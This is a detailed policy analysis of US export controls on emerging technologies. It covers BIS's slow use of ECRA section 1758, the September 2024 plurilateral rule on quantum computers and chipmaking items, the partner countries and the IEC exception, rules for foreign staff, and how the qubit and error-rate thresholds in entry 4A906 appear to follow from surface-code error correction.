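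The toxins were hard to classify as emerging or foundational. They occur in nature, so they were hardly emerging, but new methods had made them easier to synthesize and purify. A technology can also be foundational for a company that already uses it and emerging for competitors that are still developing it. BIS acknowledged that sorting technologies into the two groups had "sometimes delayed" controls. The law did not require the distinction, and neither export licensing nor CFIUS review depended on it.

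### Testing the explanations for delay

Undefined terms appear to have been a minor cause of the delay. Controls did not come faster after BIS dropped the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies in May 2022. BIS added 38 controls in the three years before that change and nine in the 31 months after it, or 14 and five if chemicals and toxins are left out. It had also controlled emerging technologies since 2019 without defining "emerging." The terms may have mattered more for foundational technologies, where BIS spent nearly two years on a notice and then issued no rule.

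Industry objections can stop a control. In 2015, BIS proposed adopting Wassenaar controls on cybersecurity tools, but it suspended the plan after companies objected that the rule was too broad and could cripple legitimate security research. It did not issue a revised rule until October 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. Going by BIS's count, these were not section 1758 controls, but officials working on the new process knew what had happened.

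Objections are a weaker explanation for the slow pace of most of the 47. BIS put the 2019 and 2020 Wassenaar items into force without asking for comments on the rules, under ECRA's exemption from normal rulemaking procedures. It did consult on the gate-all-around design software, at the urging of its technical advisory committees, and delayed that control by 60 days. Universities had reason to worry about deemed exports, but BIS addressed much of that concern by leaving fundamental research out of both of its early notices.

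The peptide synthesizer took longer. BIS (2022) asked for advice on it in September 2022, the proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register in April 2023, and the control took effect in December 2024. Officials used those 27 months to consult the public and to persuade the Australia Group, so the dates alone don't show which of the two took more time.

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that BIS wanted multilateral agreement. Gibson Dunn (2020) suggested that this partly explained the nearly two years between the first notice and the October 2020 controls. Wassenaar makes its final decisions once a year, in December, so a proposal that misses them generally waits another year. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Imposes Export Controls on Additional Emerging Technologies* (2020) predicted that working through the two regimes would delay controls but make them more effective. The control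 on geospatial software, the only one that BIS imposed before taking it to Wassenaar, never became permanent, which fits this account.

Some of the delay came from BIS rather than Wassenaar. BIS took about five months to publish the items that Wassenaar members had agreed to in 2018, ten months for those from 2019 and eight months for those from 2021, even though it had chosen to speed these items up.

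A shortage of specialists may explain some of that time. BIS named the same official as its technical contact for electronics in the rules of October 2020, March 2021 and August 2022. Another official was a contact for information security in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and for the geospatial software. Each may have had a team, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the same people handled both new technologies and routine updates.

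Disagreement among the agencies is harder to assess, because they deliberate in private. Each department has opportunities to slow the process. For example, a temporary 0Y521 entry requires the agreement of the Defense and State Departments. Both agreed to the entry for the geospatial software, and the published rules do not record any proposal that one agency blocked.

Finally, BIS had faster tools for the technologies that worried it most. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China without using section 1758 or waiting for Wassenaar. Even before then, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies*, the United States controlled more chipmaking technology than Wassenaar had agreed to. This helps explain why the 47 controls include no AI chips, though "AI chipsets"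 appeared in the 2018 notice. BIS could therefore act faster than its record under section 1758 suggests when a product was already for sale and the government saw an urgent threat. The existence of faster tools does little to explain the lack of controls on less prominent technologies that were still in the laboratory.

### Was caution what Congress asked for?

BIS can reply that Congress wanted it to be careful. The law limits controls to "essential" technologies and requires officials to weigh the likely harm to American research and hear from the public. A long list of unilateral controls, drawn up quickly from 14 broad categories, would have been hard to reconcile with those requirements. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible for the controls, argued in August 2022 that export controls "are most effective when multilaterally imposed".

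The reply is persuasive about which technologies to control but less so about the order in which to act. Section 1758 lets the government impose a control, even an interim one, before it proposes the control to other governments. BIS usually waited for other governments to agree before it imposed anything at home, an order that Congress permitted but did not require.

Delay does relatively little harm when several countries already make a product, as with the peptide synthesizer. It could do more harm when only a few American laboratories understand a technology, because a unilateral control might work for a time and the know-how can legally leave the country while officials seek consensus. Such technologies were the strongest candidates for the interim powers, yet the geospatial software is the only unilateral control in BIS's count.

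### Since January 2025

BIS planned for its emerging technology advisory committee to focus in 2025 on advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum technologies and space, but by December 2026 that work had not led to a new section 1758 control.

Congress has not amended section 1758 to set deadlines or define its terms. The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, enacted in August 2025, requires BIS to report to Congress on license applications. Congress can learn from these reports how officials treat exports that already need a license, but it will learn little about technologies that no control list entry covers, because companies rarely apply for licenses they do not need.

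## How does the September 2024 rule work, and who joined it?

On September 6, 2024, BIS began requiring licenses for quantum computers, technology for gate-all-around transistors and several other items that Wassenaar had not listed. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the controls resulted from "extensive discussions with international partners", several of which had already introduced their own.

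The rule added 18 entries to the Commerce Control List and revised nine. Eleven of the new entries relate wholly or partly to quantum computing. They cover computers above certain thresholds of size and accuracy, and much of what a laboratory needs to build one: chips and amplifiers that work near absolute zero, powerful cryogenic refrigerators, machines for testing cold devices, and silicon or germanium enriched in particular isotopes. The other seven cover gate-all-around technology, 3D printers for metal parts (with their software and know-how), coatings that protect ceramic turbine parts, and microscopes and software that can help reverse-engineer a chip. BIS also revised an existing entry to put the same license requirements on certain dry etching machines and on masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips.

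### A license requirement for every destination

BIS placed the new entries in a "900 series" of ECCNs, whose last three digits run from 900 to 979. An exporter can tell from the number alone whether an entry is one of these plurilateral controls, follows a regime's list, as 3A001 does, or is purely unilateral, in which case it usually ends in 990 to 999.

Unlike most items on the list, a 900-series item requires a license for every destination, including close allies, unless an exception applies. BIS treats applications differently depending on where the item is going.

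| Destination | License needed? | BIS's policy on applications |
|---|---|---|
| A country that BIS recognizes as having an equivalent control on the item | No | None needed |
| Any other country in group A:1 (mostly allies and partners) | Yes | Presumes approval |
| A country in group D:1 or D:5, such as China | Yes | Presumes denial |
| Anywhere else, such as Singapore | Yes | Decides case by case |

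For exports reviewed case by case, BIS considers whether the export could add to the military potential of a country of concern or destabilize the buyer's region. Companies selling quantum items to A:1 countries had 60 days, until November 5, 2024, to comply. Everyone else had to comply immediately.

BIS also ruled out most of the usual license exceptions for these items, including Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets American companies send many sensitive items to close allies without a license. A few older exceptions remain, with narrow conditions, for such things as replacement parts and certain government uses.

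The broadest exception still open is the new License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). It removes the license requirement when the destination has adopted a control on the same item with equivalent technical limits. Qualifying countries can also send the item to one another without a BIS license. Countries qualify item by item. In BIS's December 2024 table, for example, Canada qualified for quantum computers but not for cryogenic refrigerators. American exporters can send most controlled goods to Canada without a license, but they needed one for the refrigerators.

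This design gives allied governments a reason to copy the American control. BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presented the exception as a way to spare companies in participating countries the work of applying for licenses. The incentive is fairly modest, because an A:1 country can expect approval anyway and mainly saves time and paperwork. BIS estimated that the whole rule would lead to 800 more filings. It expected 50 fewer filings when it extended the exception to Denmark and Finland and broadened Japan's eligibility later that month, according to *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

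### Why the partners did not wait for Wassenaar

Because Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia can block any change to the Wassenaar list. BIS said that the "relevant multilateral regime" had not adopted the controls, without explaining why. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the European Union's later version of these controls as a response to risks that EU member states agreed to address, although the regimes could not reach unanimity on them.

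The history of section 1758 also suggests that new controls were blocked at Wassenaar. The last controls that BIS attributes to both section 1758 and Wassenaar came from the December 2021 meeting, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The later controls, on marine toxins and peptide synthesizers, came through the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong. The American proposal on geospatial software had also not won agreement by the end of 2022.

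Wassenaar's members still agreed on some changes in 2024, which the EU adopted a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The deadlock therefore seems to have been selective, blocking new controls on quantum computers and advanced chips but not every update. Wassenaar keeps its negotiations confidential, so the evidence that Russia in particular blocked these items is circumstantial.

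Acting in parallel let willing governments adopt controls without Russia's consent and without waiting for Wassenaar's annual decisions in December. It also left each government to write its own law and choose which items to include.

### Who joined, and for which items

BIS lists the eligible countries in a table on its website, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). On September 6, 2024, the table listed eight countries as eligible for at least one item: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. Denmark and Finland followed on September 17 and Norway on November 1. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia joined on December 2, bringing the total to 14.

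These are the dates on which the American exception became available, and a country's own control may have started months earlier. A country could also qualify for some items before others. Japan initially qualified only for dry etching machines and their software, and eleven days later BIS added quantum computers, gate-all-around technology and several other items to Japan's entry.

The counts below come from the September table and BIS's version of December 2, 2024. They leave out the United States.

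| Item | Partners on September 6 | Partners on December 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | 7 | 14 |
| Dry etching machines (part of 3B001) | 8 | 14 |
| Electron microscopes for imaging chips (3B903) | 7 | 14 |
| Gate-all-around technology (3E905) | 7 | 13 |
| Chips that work at cryogenic temperatures (3A901.a) | 6 | 13 |
| Cryogenic refrigerators (3A904) | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment for testing wafers at cryogenic temperatures (3B904) | 3 | 6 |
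| Enriched silicon and germanium (3C907 to 3C909) | 2 | 5 |
| 3D printers for metal (2B910) | 2 | 5 |

All 14 partners had a control on finished quantum computers that BIS accepted as equivalent, but fewer than half had one for the refrigerators, the wafer-testing equipment or the enriched materials. Only Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands qualified for the whole set. A rival that would rather build a computer than buy one could exploit this weakness by looking for the parts in a country that controls only the complete machine.

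The table also omitted South Korea and Taiwan, where Samsung and TSMC make some of the world's most advanced chips. BIS dealt with existing gate-all-around work there through a separate license, described below.

The EU reduced the unevenness in 2025 by adding controls of this kind to its common list. The European Commission adopted the update on September 8 as Delegated Regulation 2025/2003. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the list took effect on November 15. According to Hogan Lovells, this was the first time the EU list included emerging technologies that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. The new entries form a "500 series", similar to the American 900 series, and include quantum computers and parametric signal amplifiers, which boost the faint signals from quantum bits. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use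 List* (2025), the United States had already introduced many of the new controls.

The EU's common list applies in all 27 member states. Including the six partners outside the EU on BIS's table, 33 countries besides the United States have controls on quantum computers. Only eight of the 27 appear on the December 2024 table, the newest that BIS is known to have posted. Sweden, for example, now applies the EU control, but an American company cannot use the exception to sell a listed quantum computer there until BIS adds Sweden to the table.

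### Is this a section 1758 control?

The evidence conflicts on whether officials had identified these technologies under section 1758. BIS cited section 1758(c)(1) when it promised that the United States would seek to add the items to the relevant regime's list. That duty applies to technologies identified under section 1758, so the citation suggests that these had been. In the BIS press release, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler called the controls "new emerging technology controls".

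But BIS did not call the items section 1758 technologies when it explained the rule, and none of the 47 controls in its early 2025 tally is plurilateral. As of December 2026, BIS's list still did not include quantum computers or gate-all-around transistors, so the agency evidently does not class them as section 1758 technologies, though it acknowledged one of that section's duties.

BIS's reasons for the controls may explain the omission. It imposed them for national security and regional stability, a reason it does not usually add to controls on items related to conventional weapons. BIS explained it needed the second reason because no regime had agreed to the controls, and it referred exporters to the definition of "critical technologies" in the CFIUS statute. One category in that definition covers items BIS controls for regional stability. Section 1758 applies only to technologies outside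 the other categories, so an item BIS controls for this reason arguably no longer qualifies.

For investors, the label makes little difference, because a control for regional stability can trigger the same CFIUS filings as one under section 1758.

The label matters more for procedure, because section 1758 requires officials to weigh set factors and provides for notice and comment. BIS issued the 2024 rule under its general powers in ECRA and relied on section 1762, which exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS had used the same exemption before, for several section 1758 controls that Wassenaar had already approved. In 2024, however, it acted without a regime's approval, relying on agreement among a smaller group of countries.

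Skipping prior consultation let BIS issue the rule faster once the partners were ready, but companies could not publicly challenge the thresholds before they took effect. BIS invited comments afterwards on whether the new entries were clear, how the IEC exception would affect supply chains, and how stricter rules on foreign staff would affect quantum research.

### Foreign staff and General Order No. 6

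A worldwide license requirement could have disrupted research inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. BIS avoided most of this disruption by exempting people from nearly all countries. For the September 2024 rule's main technologies, the deemed-export requirement applies only to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China.

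The treatment of those people depends on the technology and on when they started work. BIS set it partly through exclusions in the rule and partly through General Order No. 6, which contains three general licenses. A general license is a standing authorization that an employer can use without applying for each person.

| Technology | D:1 or D:5 staff employed by September 6, 2024 | D:1 or D:5 staff hired later |
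|---|---|---|
| Quantum | No license needed | General license, with annual reports |
| Gate-all-around | General license, with annual reports | Individual license |
| 3D printing of metal | No license needed | Individual license |
| Dry etching | No license needed under this rule | No license needed under this rule |

None of these allowances covers someone on a US restricted-party list, such as the Entity List. The allowance for existing staff includes future versions of the same technology, so a Chinese engineer already working on a gate-all-around process keeps access when the company improves it. A new Chinese colleague needs an individual license, which BIS presumes it will deny.

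BIS treated quantum companies more generously because they depend on recruiting foreign experts. It argued that quantum research is spread across universities, companies and national laboratories around the world, and that the organizations quickest to absorb new ideas will have a major advantage. Demand for experts exceeds supply, and the United States does not train enough of its own. More than half of American degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents. Foreign employers were also becoming more attractive, partly because their budgets were growing and partly because American immigration policy was uncertain. BIS concluded that requiring a license for each person from a country of concern would be "devastating to the continued progress of future developments in the quantum field".

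In return for the general license, BIS gets information about who has access. An employer must report each year on the releases it makes under the license, giving roughly the details it would put in a license application. The first reports were due on November 5, 2024. The employer must also tell BIS within 30 days if someone with access leaves. If someone's access looks inconsistent with national security, BIS can require a license for that person's access to continue.

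For gate-all-around technology, BIS accepted that chip companies also struggle to hire and keep foreign experts, but noted that they have strong commercial reasons to protect their processes. They already limit access, vet employees and use nondisclosure agreements. BIS therefore let existing staff continue, with annual reports, and required licenses only for new hires from countries of concern.

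General Order No. 6 also includes a license that lets companies keep sending gate-all-around technology to certain partners in A:5 and A:6 countries if the partners' development or production began by September 6, 2024. The A:5 group includes South Korea, and A:6 includes Taiwan. Without this license, an American toolmaker working with a Taiwanese chip factory would have had to apply for permission and wait for a case-by-case decision. A company cannot use the license to develop or produce certain parts and equipment at the direction of a business headquartered in a country of concern.

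The quantum license leaves a gap because a Chinese citizen can lawfully learn a controlled technique at an American start-up and later return to China with it. Sharing the technique there would be an export, and BIS would presumptively deny a license for it, but BIS has little practical power over someone who has left. The reports may help BIS notice a pattern of departures, but only after the people leaving have learned the technology.

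BIS may also have overstated the harm of closing the gap. Because of the fundamental research exclusion, individual licensing would fall mainly on companies and on laboratories doing proprietary work. It could still do considerable harm, because they are the ones that turn published principles into working machines.

BIS asked employers how many people would need licenses if it withdrew the quantum general license, which countries those people came from, and whether companies would move research elsewhere. It also asked whether withdrawal would affect open research, proprietary research or both, and said it would use the answers when considering future requirements. COGR, an association of American research universities, supported aligning American controls with those of partners but stressed the value of international research collaboration.

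### Still interim after two years

The rule was apparently still interim in December 2026, more than two years after the comment period closed. Miller & Chevalier's review of notable BIS actions through mid-2026 mentions no final version. An interim final rule has full legal force and does not expire, so exporters must comply with it. The quantum general license also remains in effect indefinitely, although BIS described it as open to change.

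The table of eligible countries has changed more often than the rule. The Office of the Federal Register approved the first version on August 27, 2024, and BIS posted new ones on September 5, September 17 and December 2. The regulation refers to a version with a specific date, so BIS has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. Its October 16 amendment adopted the September 17 version and changed nothing else of substance.

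In December 2025 the exception in BIS's regulations still referred to the September 17 version of the table. Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia appeared only in the December version on the website. Under federal publishing rules, a regulation that refers to an outside document adopts only the approved edition, so an exporter relying on the December table to ship to one of those four countries had less legal certainty than one shipping to Denmark or Japan.

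BIS has continued to work on related rules. On June 4, 2026, the White House budget office announced that it had received an interim final rule from BIS called "Critical Technologies Controls", as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports. The government's regulatory agenda describes the rule only as making changes based on section 1758 controls, so it could concern almost any field. By December, BIS had added nothing to its list of section 1758 technologies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that followed in November, concerns AI chips, the companies that make them and the data centers that use them.

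## How does the rule decide which quantum computers are controlled?

Entry 4A906 controls quantum computers based on how many physical qubits they have and how often their two-qubit operations go wrong. It sets a maximum error rate for each range of qubit counts and covers a machine only if its error rate is at or below that maximum. According to published figures, no quantum computer on sale in September 2024 met any of the limits, although most of the specialized parts in the same rule were already on the market.

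### Qubits, gates and errors

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is always one or the other. A group of qubits can be in a combination of all the values that the same number of bits could hold. Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, charged atoms (ions) in electric fields, neutral atoms in laser beams, single electrons in silicon, or particles of light.

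A quantum computer calculates by applying operations called gates to qubits. Gates that act on two qubits are usually much less accurate than gates that act on one. The standard two-qubit gate is the controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, which flips one qubit if another is in state 1. On good machines in 2024, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of these gates went wrong. Many of the most valuable calculations would need millions or billions of gates, so errors would ruin the result long before the calculation finished.

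The main remedy is error correction, which spreads the information in one "logical" qubit across many physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for signs of error. In the best-studied method, the surface code, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if physical gates fail less than about 1 percent of the time. At higher failure rates, the extra qubits add errors faster than the code can remove them.

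### The limits in 4A906

| Physical qubits | Maximum C-NOT error for the entry to apply |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% (1 × 10⁻⁴) |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% (1 × 10⁻³) |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% (2 × 10⁻³) |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% (3 × 10⁻³) |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% (4 × 10⁻³) |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% (5 × 10⁻³) |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% (6 × 10⁻³) |
| 2,000 or more | No limit: the entry applies at any error rate |

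A machine with fewer than 34 qubits falls outside the table however accurate it is. The technical notes define which qubits count:

- A *physical qubit* is the basic hardware unit, before any error correction. A machine that combines 1,000 physical qubits into ten logical ones counts as having 1,000.
- *Fully controlled* means that the operator can calibrate the qubit, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read it out, as necessary.
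- *Connected* means that the machine can perform two-qubit gates between any pair of working qubits. The two need not be neighbors, since a machine can pass information along a chain of qubits.
- *Working* means that the qubit can take part in general quantum computation at the accuracy in the system's specifications.
- *C-NOT error* is the average error of C-NOT gates between neighboring physical qubits, so one excellent pair does not bring a machine under control.

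Many machines use a different two-qubit gate, which engineers can turn into a C-NOT by adding one-qubit gates. The one-qubit gates add little error, so a company's published two-qubit error is a reasonable substitute for the figure in the table.

The entry covers computers that work by applying gates or by measuring qubits prepared in advance. It excludes quantum annealers, which search for low-energy solutions to optimization problems and cannot run general quantum programs. BIS added a note for photonic computers, which create their qubits during a calculation and then discard them. Such a machine may contain no qubits when it goes through customs, but the entry still applies.

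Other paragraphs cover qubit chips, control components and measurement devices if they are "specially designed" for a computer in the table. The related technology entry, 4E906, covers the know-how for developing and producing these parts but does not list know-how for a complete computer.

### Why the error limit loosens as machines grow

According to BIS, qubit count and error rate measure different kinds of progress. A high qubit count shows that a developer can manufacture and integrate processors, control systems and readout equipment on a large scale, and a low error rate shows that the qubits are good. BIS argued that neither number is enough alone, because a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger machine with poor ones.

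The less obvious choice was to set a higher error-rate limit for machines with more qubits. For a calculation without error correction, the limit would need to fall as the number of qubits rises. If every qubit takes part in one two-qubit gate at the same time, a 34-qubit machine performs 17 gates. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, it completes the step without an error 99.8 percent of the time. A 1,100-qubit machine performs 550 gates, and at an error rate of 0.6 percent it completes the step without an error only about 4 percent of the time.

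The limits make sense if the owner intends to correct errors. A machine with more physical qubits can use larger error-correcting codes, which work with higher error rates. BIS explained that the tolerable error rate rises with the number of qubits and levels off at about 1 percent, at around 2,000 qubits. But the table has no error limit for machines of that size and above, so it would cover one with 2,000 qubits and a 5 percent error rate, which is far too high for the surface code to correct.

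### Placing real machines in the table

Google's Willow, a superconducting chip announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Google reported an average two-qubit error of 0.33 percent for the version used to test error correction and 0.14 percent for another version. Both are too high to meet the rule's limit of 0.1 percent for 100 to 199 qubits. Google nevertheless used Willow to show that a logical qubit became more reliable as the error-correcting code grew, a goal of the field for decades.

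Helios is a trapped-ion computer that Quantinuum, an American-British company, launched in November 2025. It was among the most accurate commercial machines going into 2026, with 98 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 0.08 percent. Entry 4A906 does not apply to Helios because it covers machines of that size only if their error is no higher than 0.01 percent. With two more qubits and the same error rate, Helios would fall in the next row, where the limit is 0.1 percent, and the entry would cover it.

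Magne is a neutral-atom computer that Microsoft and the American company Atom Computing agreed in 2025 to build in Denmark. They plan to finish it around the end of 2026, with about 1,200 physical qubits. Atom Computing reported an error of about 0.4 percent on a smaller machine in 2024. If Magne matches that, its error will be below the 0.6 percent limit for its size, and 4A906 will cover it. Denmark has an equivalent control, so the IEC exception would allow shipment there without a license.

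| Machine | Type | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ Forte | Trapped ions | 36 | About 0.5% | 0.01% | No |
| Quantinuum Helios | Trapped ions | 98 | 0.08% | 0.01% | No |
| Google Willow | Superconducting | 105 | 0.14% to 0.33% | 0.1% | No |
| Magne (planned) | Neutral atoms | About 1,200 | 0.4%, if it matches the earlier machine | 0.6% | Yes |
| D-Wave Advantage2 | Annealer | More than 4,400 | Not applicable | None | No |
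| Caltech atom array | Neutral atoms | 6,100 | No two-qubit gates shown | None | No |

The systems in the last two rows both have more than 2,000 qubits, the number at which the error limit disappears, but neither meets the rule's definitions. D-Wave's machine, with more than twice that number, is an annealer. Physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in a laser array in 2025 and controlled them one at a time, but they did not show gates between pairs, so the qubits were not "connected".

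The next generation of quantum computers may fall well within the rule's controls. In October 2025 IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, announced a two-qubit error rate of 0.01 percent in a laboratory test and planned to demonstrate a 256-qubit machine based on the same technique in 2026. The rule's error limit for a machine of that size is 0.2 percent, so one that kept the laboratory error rate would be below the limit by a factor of 20.

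### Could anyone buy a controlled machine in 2024?

Quantum computers were already on sale in September 2024. IBM had installed machines for customers in several countries, IonQ was selling its Forte machine, and European companies such as IQM were supplying research centers. Most users rented time on a quantum computer over the internet instead of buying one.

None of these products was close to the limits. Forte's error rate was about 50 times the limit for its size. IBM's best processors at the time, the Heron series, had more than 130 qubits and typical error rates of around 0.3 percent, three times the limit. Condor, a 1,121-qubit chip that IBM unveiled in December 2023, is the hardest case to judge. IBM did not publish enough detail to show whether it met the relatively loose limit of 0.6 percent for a chip of that size. But IBM presented Condor as an engineering milestone and did not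 sell it in volume.

BIS wrote that a "near-term generation" of quantum computers would reach the thresholds, which implies that the current generation had not. The controlled computers were therefore not yet on the market when the rule took effect, although less capable ones were.

The error limits excluded the small quantum computers then on sale, a point some critics missed. Britain had adopted the same limits earlier in 2024, and a summary on the technology news site Slashdot objected that they covered small machines of no practical use as well as large ones that did not exist. This objection was fair only for the large machines.

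### The puzzle of 34

Britain, France, Spain and other countries published matching limits before the United States did, and none gave a full explanation. The British government refused to discuss its reasons, citing national security. In New Scientist's 2024 article *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*, IonQ co-founder Christopher Monroe said people in the industry had noticed the identical numbers, but he had "no idea who determined the logic" behind them.

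In the only official American explanation for the number, BIS said that 34 qubits at the specified error rate represented "a high level of technological sophistication" that warranted control. This doesn't explain why BIS chose 34, since the same could be said of 30 or 40 qubits.

Monroe suggested that the limit might mark the point where ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one, but 34 qubits is too low for this explanation to work well. Each extra qubit doubles the memory that a full simulation needs. At 34 qubits, the simulation must store about 17 billion numbers, or roughly 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A large server could hold that in 2024, and researchers had simulated 45 qubits on a supercomputer in 2017. Simulation also doesn't explain the other seven rows or the error limits.

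Error correction explains the numbers much better. The surface code arranges its qubits in a square patch whose width, called the code's distance (*d*), determines how many errors it can correct. A patch needs *d*² qubits to hold the data and *d*² − 1 to check for errors, or 2*d*² − 1 in total. The smallest useful patch has a distance of 3 and needs 17 qubits. Two patches, the minimum for a gate between two logical qubits, need 34.

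The error limits also follow from a simple version of the standard formula. If *p* is the physical error rate and 1 percent is the level below which the code works, the logical error rate is roughly (*p*/0.01)^((*d*+1)/2). Error correction breaks even when the logical and physical error rates are equal, which happens at *p* = 0.01^((*d*+1)/(*d*−1)).

| Code distance | Qubits in two patches | Break-even error | Start of nearest row in 4A906 | Limit in that row |
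|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 0.01% | 34 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 98 | 0.10% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 194 | 0.22% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 322 | 0.32% | 350 | 0.3% |
| 11 | 482 | 0.40% | 500 | 0.4% |
| 13 | 674 | 0.46% | 700 | 0.5% |
| 17 | 1,154 | 0.56% | 1,100 | 0.6% |
| 23 | 2,114 | 0.66% | 2,000 | None |

The formula's results, rounded to one digit, match every error limit in the regulation. The rounding also explains why the later rows have uneven widths. A distance of 15 gives 0.52 percent, which rounds to the same 0.5 percent as a distance of 13, so it needs no separate row. The results for distances of 19 and 21 likewise round to 0.6 percent. For very large codes, the break-even error approaches 1 percent, the level at which BIS said the tolerable error rate stops rising.

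No government has confirmed that officials derived the table this way, and the formula leaves out a constant that real codes need. But so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The table seems to mark the point where a machine with two logical qubits would start to benefit from error correction. This fits BIS's stated concern with machines ready to scale up.

The rule's limits are far below what a quantum computer would need to break widely used encryption, the threat that governments mention most often. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a common type of encryption key would take just under a million physical qubits with error rates of 0.1 percent. If governments waited for such a machine before imposing controls, rivals would already have learned how to build most of it.

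### The parts and materials behind the machine

Unlike the computers, most of the quantum parts and materials in the rule were already products.

| Item | Limit | On sale in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Very cold refrigerators (3A904.a) | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 K, for more than 48 hours | Yes |
| Two-stage pulse tube coolers (3A904.b) | Able to stay below 4 K, with at least 1.5 watts of cooling at or below 4.2 K | Yes |
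| Cryogenic CMOS chips (3A901.a) | Designed to work at or below 4.5 K | Mostly still in development |
| Parametric amplifiers (3A901.b) | Designed for use below 1 K at 2 to 15 GHz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels | Yes, from a few small companies |
| Cryogenic wafer probers (3B904) | Test devices at or below 4.5 K, on wafers at least 100 mm wide | Yes, from a few makers |
| Purified silicon and germanium (3C907 to 3C909) | Less than 0.08% of the unwanted isotopes | Yes, in small quantities |

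**Refrigerators.** Superconducting processors typically run at or below 0.02 K, a fiftieth of a degree above absolute zero, because heat disturbs their qubits. Each added qubit needs more wiring and components, which carry heat into the refrigerator, so a refrigerator's cooling power roughly indicates how large a processor it can hold. The database page *Classification Details* gives the cooling-power limit as 600 microwatts (µW). Text copied from the official PDF of the rule can lose the Greek letter µ and show 600 milliwatts (mW), which is a thousand times too high.

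BIS said it based the limit on systems already on the market. Small ones tend to go to basic research and the most powerful ones to developers of large quantum computers, although BIS admitted that the division was "not clear-cut". The Finnish manufacturer Bluefors sells products on both sides of the limit. The University of Central Florida's *Sole Source Justification* (October 2024) justifies buying a Bluefors LD250 for research on superconducting quantum systems. That model provides a nominal 250 microwatts at 0.1 K, which is below the limit. The larger XLD series, also listed in Bluefors' *Dilution Refrigerator Measurement Systems*, can provide about 1,000 microwatts, which is above it.

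Pulse tube coolers provide the first stage of cooling, bringing the equipment down to around 4 K. The limit of 1.5 watts matches the rating of the PT415, a cooler that the American company Cryomech had sold for years. The control reaches well beyond quantum computing, the technology that prompted it, because physicists use such coolers for many other purposes.

**Cryogenic chips and amplifiers.** Conventional control chips work only down to about −40 °C, so builders usually keep them outside the refrigerator and run cables to the qubits. With thousands of qubits, the cables take up too much room and slow the signals. Chips that work at 4 K could sit inside the refrigerator, much closer to the qubits. BIS described these chips as still in development. Intel and others had built working examples, but few were for sale, so these chips are the clearest pre-commercial item among the parts.

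Parametric amplifiers are used to read superconducting qubits because the signal that reveals a qubit's state is so weak that an ordinary amplifier would bury it in noise. By the usual convention, an amplifier with a noise figure of 0.015 decibels adds about as much noise as an object at 1 K would emit. Start-ups such as QuantWare in the Netherlands and Silent Waves in France were selling parametric amplifiers before the rule.

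BIS controlled cryogenic wafer probers because faster testing lets developers improve their devices faster. Developers once had to cut up a wafer, mount a chip in a refrigerator and wait for it to cool before they could test it. A cryogenic prober cools the whole wafer and tests many devices in one session. Intel, Bluefors and the Finnish company Afore introduced one in 2019, and a later sales page, *Quantum Cryogenics*, advertises a machine that keeps a wafer below 4.5 K while 44 high-frequency probes touch it.

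The rule controls purified silicon and germanium, which some developers use to store a qubit in the spin of an electron. About 5 percent of the atoms in natural silicon are silicon-29, whose nuclei act like tiny magnets and disturb the qubit. The control applies to silicon with less than 0.08 percent silicon-29, and the limit for germanium applies to germanium-73 in the same way. BIS noted that suppliers normally ship these materials with a certificate of their isotopic content, which exporters can check against the limit. The certificates also show that the materials were already being traded.

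BIS controlled quantum computers that were not yet on the market by restricting exports of parts that companies already sold. Controls on parts can slow a rival's development earlier, but they impose immediate costs on existing businesses. They also depend more on foreign cooperation, because several leading suppliers are European. The EU's 2025 list covers most of the same parts, according to the University of Liège.

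### Are fixed thresholds a good idea?

Numerical limits have practical advantages. As with the peptide synthesizers, a manufacturer can check its own machine against the limit. Governments can also copy numbers into their own laws more reliably than they can copy a judgment. Slides from the Singapore government on new export controls show that the European counterpart of 4A906 uses the same two measurements. Because BIS set the limits before a market developed, companies knew what they were before they had customers they could lose.

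People can misread the numbers. The Singapore slides illustrate the quantum entry with a 72-qubit Google chip, but the entry covers a machine of that size only if its error rate is 0.01 percent or lower. Even the better version of Willow, a later chip, has 14 times that error rate.

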